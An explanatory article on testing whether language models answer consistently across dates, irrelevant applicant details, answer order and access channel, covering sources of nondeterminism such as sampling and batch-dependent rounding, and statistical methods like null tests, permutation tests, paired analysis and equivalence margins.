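# Testing whether language models answer consistently across time, irrelevant details, input order and access channel

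## What a consistency test compares

A consistency test checks whether an AI system gives the same answer when nothing that should affect the answer has changed. The tester sends the same input under two or more conditions, or sends versions of it that differ only in ways that should not matter, and checks whether the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. Most of the systems tested are language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and write a continuation. Companies usually run these programs on their own servers, so the people who depend on the answers can see the inputs and outputs but very little of what happens in between.

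For example, a welfare office might want a language model to help its staff with a housing benefit. The staff paste in the rules of the scheme and the facts of one case. Sarah Miller rents a flat, works 14 hours a week and has £4,000 in savings. They ask the model to choose between "eligible", "not eligible" and "refer to a caseworker". Before relying on the model, the office tries the question under four conditions.

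The test across time sends the same text in March and again in September. The text includes the rules, so the answer should stay the same even if a new benefit year has begun. Drift is a shift in the mix of answers to a fixed set of such questions between the two dates. A change in the answer to a single question, from "eligible" to "not eligible", is called a flip, a term also used for the other conditions.

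The office then keeps the date fixed and changes the applicant's name to Fatima Hussain. The scheme has no rule about names, so the name is irrelevant, and a decision that changes with it is inconsistent.

Reversing the list of answers tests whether their order affects the model's choice. If the model picks "eligible" when that option is first and "refer to a caseworker" when the reversal puts that option first, its choice depends on an option's place in the list. This is called a position effect.

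Finally, the question reaches the same model through two channels when a clerk types it into the company's chat app and the office's own software sends it directly. Inconsistency is hardest to define here, because the app may add its own instructions and a chattier or shorter reply is not a fault. But the office can reasonably expect the same decision from both channels.

### How a request reaches the model

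Software talks to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for sending requests and receiving replies. Each request goes to an endpoint, which is one provider's API address for one named model. The request contains settings and a prompt, the text the model reads. In a chat app, the user types only part of the prompt. The app usually adds a system prompt before the user's text, with instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects, and the user often never sees it. Changing the system prompt can change the answers even if the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X.

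On the provider's side, software looks up which model the name stands for, may run a safety filter, and passes the request to a machine. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. It then converts the tokens back into text, may filter the reply too, and sends it to the user.

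Temperature is the setting that controls how random each draw is. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, then the probability of drawing it is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 only 62%. Close to zero it wins nearly every time, though even then identical requests can get different replies, because the scores themselves wobble a little from one request to the next.

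Any step on this route can change without the user doing anything. Chauvin and colleagues say that providers may replace their hardware or software, retrain the model to block a new misuse, or save money with a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. They say some providers might also switch to a lighter model at busy hours.

Providers offer some protection through snapshots, which are fixed, usually dated versions of a model that they say they will not change. An alias, by contrast, is a general name that the provider points at newer models as they come out. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed the documentation and contracts of five model developers and one hosting company, and found that four of the six offer names pinned to a fixed version. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name will stay the same, and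 even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can change the output of an unchanged model. A provider can also redirect a name to a different model, as Google has done since 8 October 2026 by sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

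Facchini uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider serves the same model and "product drift" for the replacement of the model. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but a tester who sees only outputs can't tell which has occurred, only that the same model name now returns something different.

### Who runs these tests

A developer who has built a product on a hosted model wants to know whether the product still works, so changes in individual answers matter a lot. If a benefits tool starts rejecting a type of applicant it used to accept, the developer has a problem even if the average score hasn't changed.

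If an endpoint has changed since a result was published, a replication may fail because of that change even if the original finding was correct. Often the original model is no longer available. Of the four models that Facchini first tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same identifier a year later.

Auditors and regulators need one test that compares applicants, to find out whether a name or another personal detail affects decisions, and a separate test that compares dates, to find out how long that finding stays true. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who hire with the help of AI tools have had to get an outside auditor to check those tools for bias since July 2023, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments and later monitoring for high-risk systems. As Facchini argues, an annual audit relies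 on the system behaving much the same all year, and when somebody else hosts the model, neither the employer nor the auditor controls whether it does.

### Deciding that a feature is irrelevant

The tester has to decide which features of an input "should not matter". The comma in 1,200 + 300 is about as safe a case as there is, since removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Even this depends on a convention, because a German reader may read "1,200" as 1.2. Relevance also depends on the task. A patient's sex is irrelevant to how a nurse should splint a broken finger but highly relevant to the likely causes of pain in the lower abdomen. There can therefore be no general list of irrelevant features, and the tester has to judge each feature for the task at hand and defend that judgement.

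Sometimes logic shows that two answers should match. The shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A if every street runs both ways, but it may not be if some streets are one-way. Similarly, swapping the names in a question changes the meaning of some questions but not others. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" are the same question, while "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" are not. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses both pairs to test whether models recognise duplicate questions. A tester who assumed that swapping two names never matters would mark a correct model as faulty on the second pair.

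In other cases the defence is moral or legal, and people disagree about it. An employer who knows nothing about an applicant's productivity might use the average of the applicant's racial group as a guide, which economists call statistical discrimination. Bertrand and Duflo have argued that this is easier to defend than discrimination based on dislike, because it is in theory efficient. Quillian and Midtbøen (2020), in *Comparative Perspectives on Racial Discrimination in Hiring*, reject the argument because the applicant still loses out regardless of their own qualities, and because the practice can create the inequalities that seem to justify it. They add that the law forbids both kinds equally. On their view, race is irrelevant to a hiring decision even where it carries statistical information. That seems the right reading for a test of fair treatment, but it is a standard about what a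 decision-maker may use, so data on what predicts productivity cannot settle it.

It is less clear whether a founder's university should count as an irrelevant detail. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university, and the models gave more to founders from elite universities. Facchini does not call this unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and the premium might be economically justified. Funds with different policies could therefore disagree on whether the premium is an inconsistency or sound judgement.

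### Consistency, correctness and variety

A model can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. It might declare Sarah Miller ineligible on both dates, under both names, in both orders and through both channels, when the rules plainly entitle her to the money. A program that answered "not eligible" to every question would pass every time.

A failure is more informative than a pass. If a question has exactly one right answer and the model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. This is the method's main attraction, because checking answers directly is often slow, expensive or impossible. Changes over time are awkward to classify because they may be corrections. If the model was wrong in March and right in September, the change helps applicants but causes problems for a researcher who needs to reproduce the March figures.

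Many requests have no single right answer. For example, a model asked twice for a poem can write two different good ones. A tester can then compare a narrower property that should stay the same, such as the poem's language, or compare whole distributions of replies. Chauvin and colleagues compare distributions, treating two APIs, or one API at two dates, as equivalent if and only if the distribution of responses is the same for every prompt. By that definition, any two poems could come from a consistent model. But a model that wrote sonnets in four out of ten replies last spring and now never writes one has changed, even if each new poem is as good as the old ones.

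### Where the method came from

The idea of changing one personal detail and holding the rest fixed comes from field experiments on discrimination. Scholars and community groups ran the first paired tests in American housing markets in the 1950s, according to Oh and Yinger. In Britain, as Quillian and Midtbøen recount, W. W. Daniel worried that sceptics would not believe immigrants' own reports of discrimination, so he hired actors to apply for jobs in person. In 40 tests, 15 white applicants and one non-white applicant got a positive reply. His report contributed to the Race Relations Act of 1968. In 1970, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke sent applications by post instead and used applicants' names to signal ethnicity.

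Some studies of hiring discrimination send actors to apply for jobs, but any two actors differ in many ways and know what the study is about. Written applications avoid both problems. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned names to nearly 5,000 résumés and sent them to employers in Boston and Chicago. The same résumé sometimes had a typically white name and sometimes a typically African-American one. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while the others needed to send about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be attributed to them, but the random assignment doesn't show what employers inferred from the names. They might have suggested social class as well as race, so Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates with the education of mothers who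 chose each name, and found little relationship. Tests that swap names in prompts to language models use the same design, and their results could also reflect class as well as race.

Survey researchers have studied how order affects answers. In a 1948 experiment, which Schuman and Presser later repeated, interviewers asked Americans whether their country should admit Communist reporters and whether a Communist country should admit American ones. People agreed to admit Communist reporters much less often when that question came first, according to Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's work. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) studied the order of answer options that have no natural sequence, which is the closest human parallel to the reversed list in the benefits case. Survey researchers have to give each version to a different group, because a person who has heard one version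 can't come to the other fresh. A tester can put both versions to the same language model by starting a new session that keeps nothing from the last one.

The formal statement of what a tester may expect comes from software engineering. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) addressed the oracle problem, the difficulty of checking programs whose output nobody can easily verify. They proposed deriving a new input from an old one and checking the relation between the two outputs. For instance, if two equations in a system of linear equations are swapped, the solution must stay the same; if it changes, the program has a bug. The review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), also called *Metamorphic Testing*, defines such a relation as a "necessary property" of the algorithm, meaning that it follows logically from what the algorithm is supposed to compute. The approach takes little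 effort, and one simple relation led researchers to over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers.

Ribeiro and colleagues brought this approach to language software in 2020 with CheckList, a method and a tool for generating tests in bulk. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as adding a typo or replacing one city name with another. Its directional tests make a change that should shift the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message about an airline should not make the sentiment more positive. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple cases with known answers. These catch programs that pass every invariance test by always giving the same reply.

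The team used CheckList to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the percentage of invariance tests on messages to airlines that each service failed.

| Change to the message | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
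| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |

None of these tests required anyone to label the messages by hand. They also don't show how often the services were wrong overall. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) explains, CheckList checks whether a pair of outputs satisfies the expected relation, not whether each output is correct. To use the method on today's language models, the tester first has to measure how often a model's answer changes when the input doesn't. CheckList counts a changed prediction as a failure, but a model that draws its words at random may give different answers to the same input.

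## Why identical requests get different answers, and how to test for a real difference

An unchanged model can answer the same request differently for two reasons. First, providers deliberately have their software draw each token at random to make replies more varied. Second, answers vary as a side effect of how computers add numbers, even when the tester turns off the random draw.

### Random draws

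Suppose a model has to answer "approve" or "reject". With only two tokens in the running, the temperature formula from the previous section reduces to

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where *g* is the gap between the two scores, "approve" minus "reject". At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.85 gives a 70% chance of approval.

If the model approves with probability *p*, two runs of the unchanged system on the same input under the same condition give different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is the model's self-disagreement on that question. At *p* = 0.7, an office that sends the same application through twice will get two different decisions 42% of the time, even when nothing is wrong with the system. Self-disagreement is highest, at 50%, when the model is evenly split, and zero when it always gives the same answer.

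Self-disagreement varies from question to question, so an average over a set can be misleading. On a set of 100 questions, an average of 2% might mean that the model's answers vary slightly on every question, or that it always gives the same answer to 95 of them and is close to a coin toss on the other five.

### What remains at temperature zero

The same prompt often gets different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token and so should in theory always give the same reply. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reported that the programs ChatGPT wrote varied from run to run at this setting, though less than at the default temperature of 1.

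The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum affects its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but a model's scores come from very long sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

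Researchers disagree about why the order of arithmetic operations changes between identical requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. Horace He quotes that explanation and rejects it. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit every time, which would not happen if thread scheduling were changing the order.

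His own explanation is that batch size varies. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and adds up the partial results, which changes the order of addition. The number of people using the service at that moment therefore affects the rounding in everyone's scores. The server would produce exactly the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set.

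He then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He repeated the test after replacing the programs that do the model's arithmetic with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on a single installation.

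How often the model disagreed with itself in this experiment depends on what the tester compares. No single reply appeared more than 7.8% of the time, so two random replies differ somewhere at least 92% of the time. They differ in the birthplace they give only 1.6% of the time, and both versions are true because Queens is part of New York City. A consistency test that compares whole texts word for word will mostly find differences of this kind.

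Batch-invariant sums are slower. In He's speed test, an ordinary server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with one improved component took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, have since built on the method. Customers of a hosted model cannot install it themselves, though, because the provider decides what software to run.

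The type of GPU also affects the answer, because different types add numbers in different orders. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different machines. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small open models on four sets of problems at temperature zero, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and problem set, at least two GPU types gave different replies. When the GPU type stayed the same and only the make-up of the batches varied, 6% to 25% of pairs of replies differed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, and none differed in the other two.

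### Why tiny differences matter

Rounding errors this small can change a reply only where two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model's next word was likely to be either "know" or "have". On one set-up, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". On another, they were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know" and the rest of the reply diverged.

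Near-ties between tokens are rare, but a long reply has many chances to include one. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of tokens had a gap of less than 0.1 between the two best scores, which means odds of roughly 52 to 48 if no other token is likely. If each token has a chance *p* of flipping, a reply of *L* tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^L. With a 0.2% chance per token, 18% of 100-token replies and 86% of 1,000-token replies would diverge. Reasoning models are the most exposed because they write at length before they answer.

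Replies with different wording often still reach the same answer. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, more than 90% of its replies to one set of maths problems diverged between set-ups, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point. The standard deviation was 9 points on AIME'24, a harder set with just 30 problems, each worth more than 3 points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes similar swings in an earlier study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), where accuracy at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs.

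Computing with more digits makes replies diverge less often but doesn't eliminate divergence. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the replies diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. Cooper and colleagues show why no level of precision prevents every flip: ten times less noise only makes flips about ten times rarer. They instead fixed the order of most of the sums. The three GPU types then produced identical texts in eleven of the twelve combinations and differed on one problem in the twelfth.

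Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this variation by repeating prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero and dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. This gave 24% for gpt-4o-mini, reached through OpenAI's API, and 9% for a Llama model on a local machine. But the measure can't reach zero, because 20 identical replies still score 1/20, or 5%. It also depends heavily on the number of runs. Nicholson takes it as roughly the chance that a second call gives a new answer, but in the Feynman experiment the measure would be 8%, even though at least 92% of pairs differed. The share of pairs that disagree is a better measure, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs.

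According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns that identical requests may get slightly different outputs, and offers customers a seed and a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes. A seed fixes the random draws used to pick each token, but the model's scores for the possible tokens can still vary. Testers can't always set the temperature to zero either, because some reasoning models don't accept that setting, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark.

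At ordinary temperatures, the random draw matters much more than the rounding. In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, changing the GPU typically moved the gap between the two best scores by about 0.06. When a decision rests on a single token, that shift changes the token's probability by about 1.3 percentage points if it started at 70%, and by 0.06 points if it started at 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found the variation negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Such a small shift can still mislead a tester who collects thousands of replies, because averaging reduces the noise from random draws but not the effect of a lasting hardware change.

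### Why counting flips can miss a real change

The simplest way to compare two conditions is to run each question once in each and count the flips. Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.7 in March, so that two March runs disagree 42% of the time. By September the probability has risen to 0.8. A March run and a September run disagree if the first approves and the second rejects, or the reverse:

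0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

The model has become noticeably more generous, and its answers flip less often. A tester who treated 42% as the normal level of noise and looked only for higher rates would miss the change.

The reason is that the model also became more decided. Two September runs disagree only 32% of the time. In general, if the probabilities in the two conditions are *p* and *q*, then

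flip rate between conditions = average of the two self-disagreements + (p − q)².

Suppose a model approves a request 70% of the time in one condition and 80% in the other. Independent answers from the two conditions will differ, or "flip", 38% of the time, but two answers from the same condition already differ 37% of the time on average. Flip counts can reveal the change only if the tester has measured this self-disagreement in both conditions, and even then a ten-point rise in approvals adds only one point to the flip rate. Comparing the approval rates directly shows the full ten-point difference. Counting flips works well only when self-disagreement is close to zero, because then nearly any flip means that something has changed.

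Setting the temperature to zero can hide real changes in a model's answers and exaggerate trivial ones. At zero, a model choosing between approval and rejection always picks the likelier word. If its probability of approving rises from 0.7 to 0.8, it approves every time in both cases, so the change disappears. A trivial rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would turn every rejection into an approval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model averages 67% on a true-or-false test at a temperature of 1 but scores 75% at zero, although its underlying scores are the same. Testers should use the same temperature as the product.

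When an answer is a single token, testers can also remove the random draw by scoring log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these, and Miller recommends scoring them when they are available. Log probability tracking uses log probabilities to monitor hosted models.

Otherwise the tester has to collect enough runs. To detect a change from *p* to *q*, each condition needs about

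n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real change of this size four times in five. For 0.7 against 0.8 the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 runs per condition. With only 20 runs per condition, the test would catch the same change about one time in nine. A smaller change costs much more: telling 0.70 from 0.75 takes about 1,250 runs per condition.

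### The null test

Before comparing a model's answers from March and September, the tester should run a null test. This applies the planned comparison to two samples taken from the same system under the same condition, such as two sets of answers from March. Any difference between them is noise.

With 290 runs in each sample and a true approval rate of 70%, the two measured rates will be within about 7.5 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A gap of 6 points between March and September would be weak evidence of a change. The tester should also repeat the null test many times or on many questions, and count how often it reports a difference. At the 5% level that should happen about one time in 20. If it happens much more often, the test is producing too many false alarms and its other results can't be trusted. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition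 Drift in Language Models*, compared 40 model set-ups with themselves on one group of questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, which is the number expected by chance.

The two null samples should differ as much as the real samples will in every respect except the one under test. Two samples taken five minutes apart meet similar traffic and perhaps the same machines, so they will look more alike than samples from different days. A tester who uses them to set the noise level may later mistake ordinary day-to-day variation for a new model. It is safer to spread each sample over several days and times of day. When both conditions are available at once, as with two names or two channels, the tester can alternate between them.

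Null tests can also uncover mistakes in the set-up. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the system prompt. When their runs continued past midnight, the date changed, and GPUs that would otherwise have agreed gave different outputs on up to 37.6% of the prompts. This looked like a hardware effect. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported experiments. Testers should save the full text that reaches the model, not only the part that changes from question to question.

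### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates the noise level from the comparison's own data. If the condition made no difference, the labels "March" and "September" would be arbitrary, and the tester could swap them freely between runs.

Suppose the office sends the housing-benefit question ten times in each month. The model answers "eligible" five times in March and nine times in September, which looks like a big change. The tester takes all 20 answers, 14 of them "eligible", shuffles them, deals them into two groups of ten and records the gap between the groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a gap chance alone produces. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one:

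p-value = (1/B) × Σ 1{S⁽ᵇ⁾ ≥ S},

where *S* is the real gap, *S*⁽ᵇ⁾ is the gap in shuffle number *b*, *B* is the number of shuffles, and 1{…} counts 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. This case is small enough to work out exactly. Of the 184,756 ways to deal the answers, 26,026 give a gap of four or more, so the p-value is 0.14. Five against nine out of ten is quite compatible with no change at all.

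The method works for almost any measure of difference, because the tester can see from the shuffles how that measure varies by chance. For the office's three possible answers, the tester could add up the differences in each answer's share. Chauvin and colleagues apply the method to log probabilities. They compute each token's mean log probability in each sample, then average the distances between the two samples' means. Model Equality Testing, a method for comparing endpoints, uses a distance between whole replies.

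A test can only detect differences in what it measures. Comparing approval rates will miss a model that approves as often as before but gives worse reasons, and comparing whole texts will flag harmless changes in wording. The tester should choose the measure before looking at the data, because trying several and reporting the one that shows the clearest difference increases the false alarms that the test was meant to limit.

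Shuffling labels is valid only between interchangeable runs. If the data cover 50 questions, the tester has to shuffle labels within each question, because runs of an easy question and a hard one are not interchangeable. If the tester sent all the March runs in one busy hour and all the September runs in a quiet one, the test may correctly detect a difference that comes from server load. A small p-value shows that the samples differ by more than chance, but it doesn't identify the cause.

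### Comparing the same questions

Most consistency tests use many questions, and the model's answers vary a lot from question to question. Comparing two overall averages includes all that variation as noise. A paired analysis removes most of it by calculating the change on each question and then averaging the changes. In the following invented example, the tester has run each question so many times that the approval rates are almost exact.

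| Question | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | +10 |
| Average | 50% | 58% | +8 |

If we treat the numbers as two unrelated groups of five, their averages differ by 8 points with a standard error of about 20, which is no evidence of a real difference. But the changes within each pair vary so little that their average, also 8 points, has a standard error of 2, which shows a clear rise.

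Miller recommends this method for comparing two models, and it suits a consistency test even better. Its advantage depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated, as the formula for the variance of the difference between two averages over *n* questions shows:

Var(difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. If the two sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. If a model hasn't changed much, its new scores should correlate more strongly than that with its earlier ones, so pairing should reduce the variance even more.

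Changes in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average. If ten questions move from 20% to 60% approval and ten others move from 60% to 20%, the average change is zero. A permutation test on the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, can detect this. Noise usually makes that average greater than zero even for an unchanged model, so the tester has to compare it with the averages from the shuffled data.

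### Repeated runs are not new questions

Running the housing-benefit question 1,000 times in each month can show precisely whether the model has changed on that question. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model has become more generous to applicants in general, because every run uses the same application.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The uncertainty in an average score then has two parts, one from which questions the tester happened to choose and one from the randomness of the answers. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average is

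(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

Running each question more times reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Going from one run to two then cuts the total variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, so any reduction beyond that has to come from adding new questions.

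The same logic applies to the difference between two conditions. In one of Miller's examples, a paired test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one run per question in each condition, or 7.5 points with ten. If the tester instead used the same number of calls to run ten times as many questions once each, the formula gives about 4.2 points. Repeats are useful when new questions are hard to write, or when the tester cares about particular questions for their own sake, such as a developer's fixed set of important cases.

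Questions can also be related to each other. If a tester makes 20 versions of one application by changing small details, the model's answers to them will tend to rise and fall together, and the 20 versions carry less information than 20 separate applications. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller gives this formula for the standard error of an average change when there are clusters:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ),

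where *d_ic* is the change on question *i* in cluster *c*, and *d̄* is the average change. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction therefore reinforce each other, while unrelated ones tend to cancel.

Correcting for clusters can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test that Miller examined, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the clusters. For a maths test that repeats the same 250 questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. A permutation test should also account for clusters by moving all versions of a question together.

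Evaluators often don't follow this advice. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical test pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its true size, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 33% of the time. Kaplan also cites a 2025 study by Wang, which separated noise due to the questions from noise due to the answers and found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a normal temperature, with error bars, rather than a single run at temperature zero.

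### Many comparisons

A tester who checks 20 questions separately, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model is the same. A monitor that tests one endpoint every hour at that level will raise about 440 false alarms a year. Consistency tests constantly run into this problem because testers can easily add another name, option order or date.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each one has to be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. Telling 0.7 from 0.8 now takes about 550 runs per condition instead of 290. When the tester is only screening for questions to examine further, a milder method such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may be more suitable.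 It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions but still lets some through, so the tester has to check every flagged question again with new runs.

New runs are necessary because the biggest apparent change on any one question is usually partly due to chance. If the tester picks that question and reports its p-value as though it were the only one tested, the result is worth very little. The same is true if the tester checks the results every day and stops as soon as they become significant. Whenever possible, the tester should name one main comparison in advance, such as the average change over all questions, and treat other comparisons as leads to follow up.

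### When nothing shows up

When a test finds no significant difference, the model may be consistent, or the test may be too small to detect a difference. Suppose a model approves 70% of applications in 290 runs one month and 71% in 290 runs in a later month. The difference is far from significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a model that now approves seven more applications in every hundred.

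To claim that the model is consistent, the tester has to choose the largest difference that would not matter, called the equivalence margin, and then show that the real difference is smaller. With a margin of 5 points either way, the usual rule is to claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the method runs two tests, one for each end of the range, at the 5% level.) The result above does not meet this rule. If the approval rate really is 70% in both months, the tester needs about 1,440 runs per condition for an 80% chance of passing, roughly five times as many as it took to detect a ten-point change.

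The right margin depends on how much harm a changed answer could do. Five percentage points may be harmless in a tool that suggests email titles, but in an office that decides 1,000 borderline claims a year, it affects 50 households. Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats the purpose, because some margin is always wide enough for a pass. A tester who didn't set one in advance can still report the interval, as Kaplan does, and let readers judge how large a change the test could have missed.

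With enough data, testers are likely to mistake a trivial difference for an important one. With 100,000 runs in each month, a rise from 70.0% to 70.6% would be statistically significant, but a provider could cause a shift of that size just by moving its traffic to a different type of GPU. The difference would be real but well within a five-point margin.

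## Experiments that change formatting, wording or irrelevant text

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a test that keeps the words of a prompt and changes only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. One version might end with "Answer:" and another with "ANSWER -". The test's result is the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. According to Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the team found spreads of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

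GSM-IC, also from 2023, added irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For example, a problem about the price of apples might include a sentence about the shopkeeper's age. Models did substantially worse on the altered problems. GSM-Symbolic (2024) generated new versions of GSM8K problems with different names and numbers. One variant added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell there too.

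Newer models still react to both kinds of change, but researchers disagree about how much of the reaction comes from the model and how much from how testers score its replies.

### Formatting

Many tests put a few solved examples before the real question, to show the model what kind of answer to give. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried 30 separators, including the comma, the question mark and the line break, on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the spread in percentage points.

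| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The larger Llama model was more accurate than the smaller one but not reliably steadier. The team could also put any of the models at the top of the MMLU ranking by choosing the separator.

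The spread between the best and worst scores tends to grow as more formats are tested, even when format makes no difference. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly under every format. If each of 30 formats is run once, the best score will typically beat the worst by about 19 points. With MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the gap would be below 2 points, so chance can't explain the MMLU spreads.

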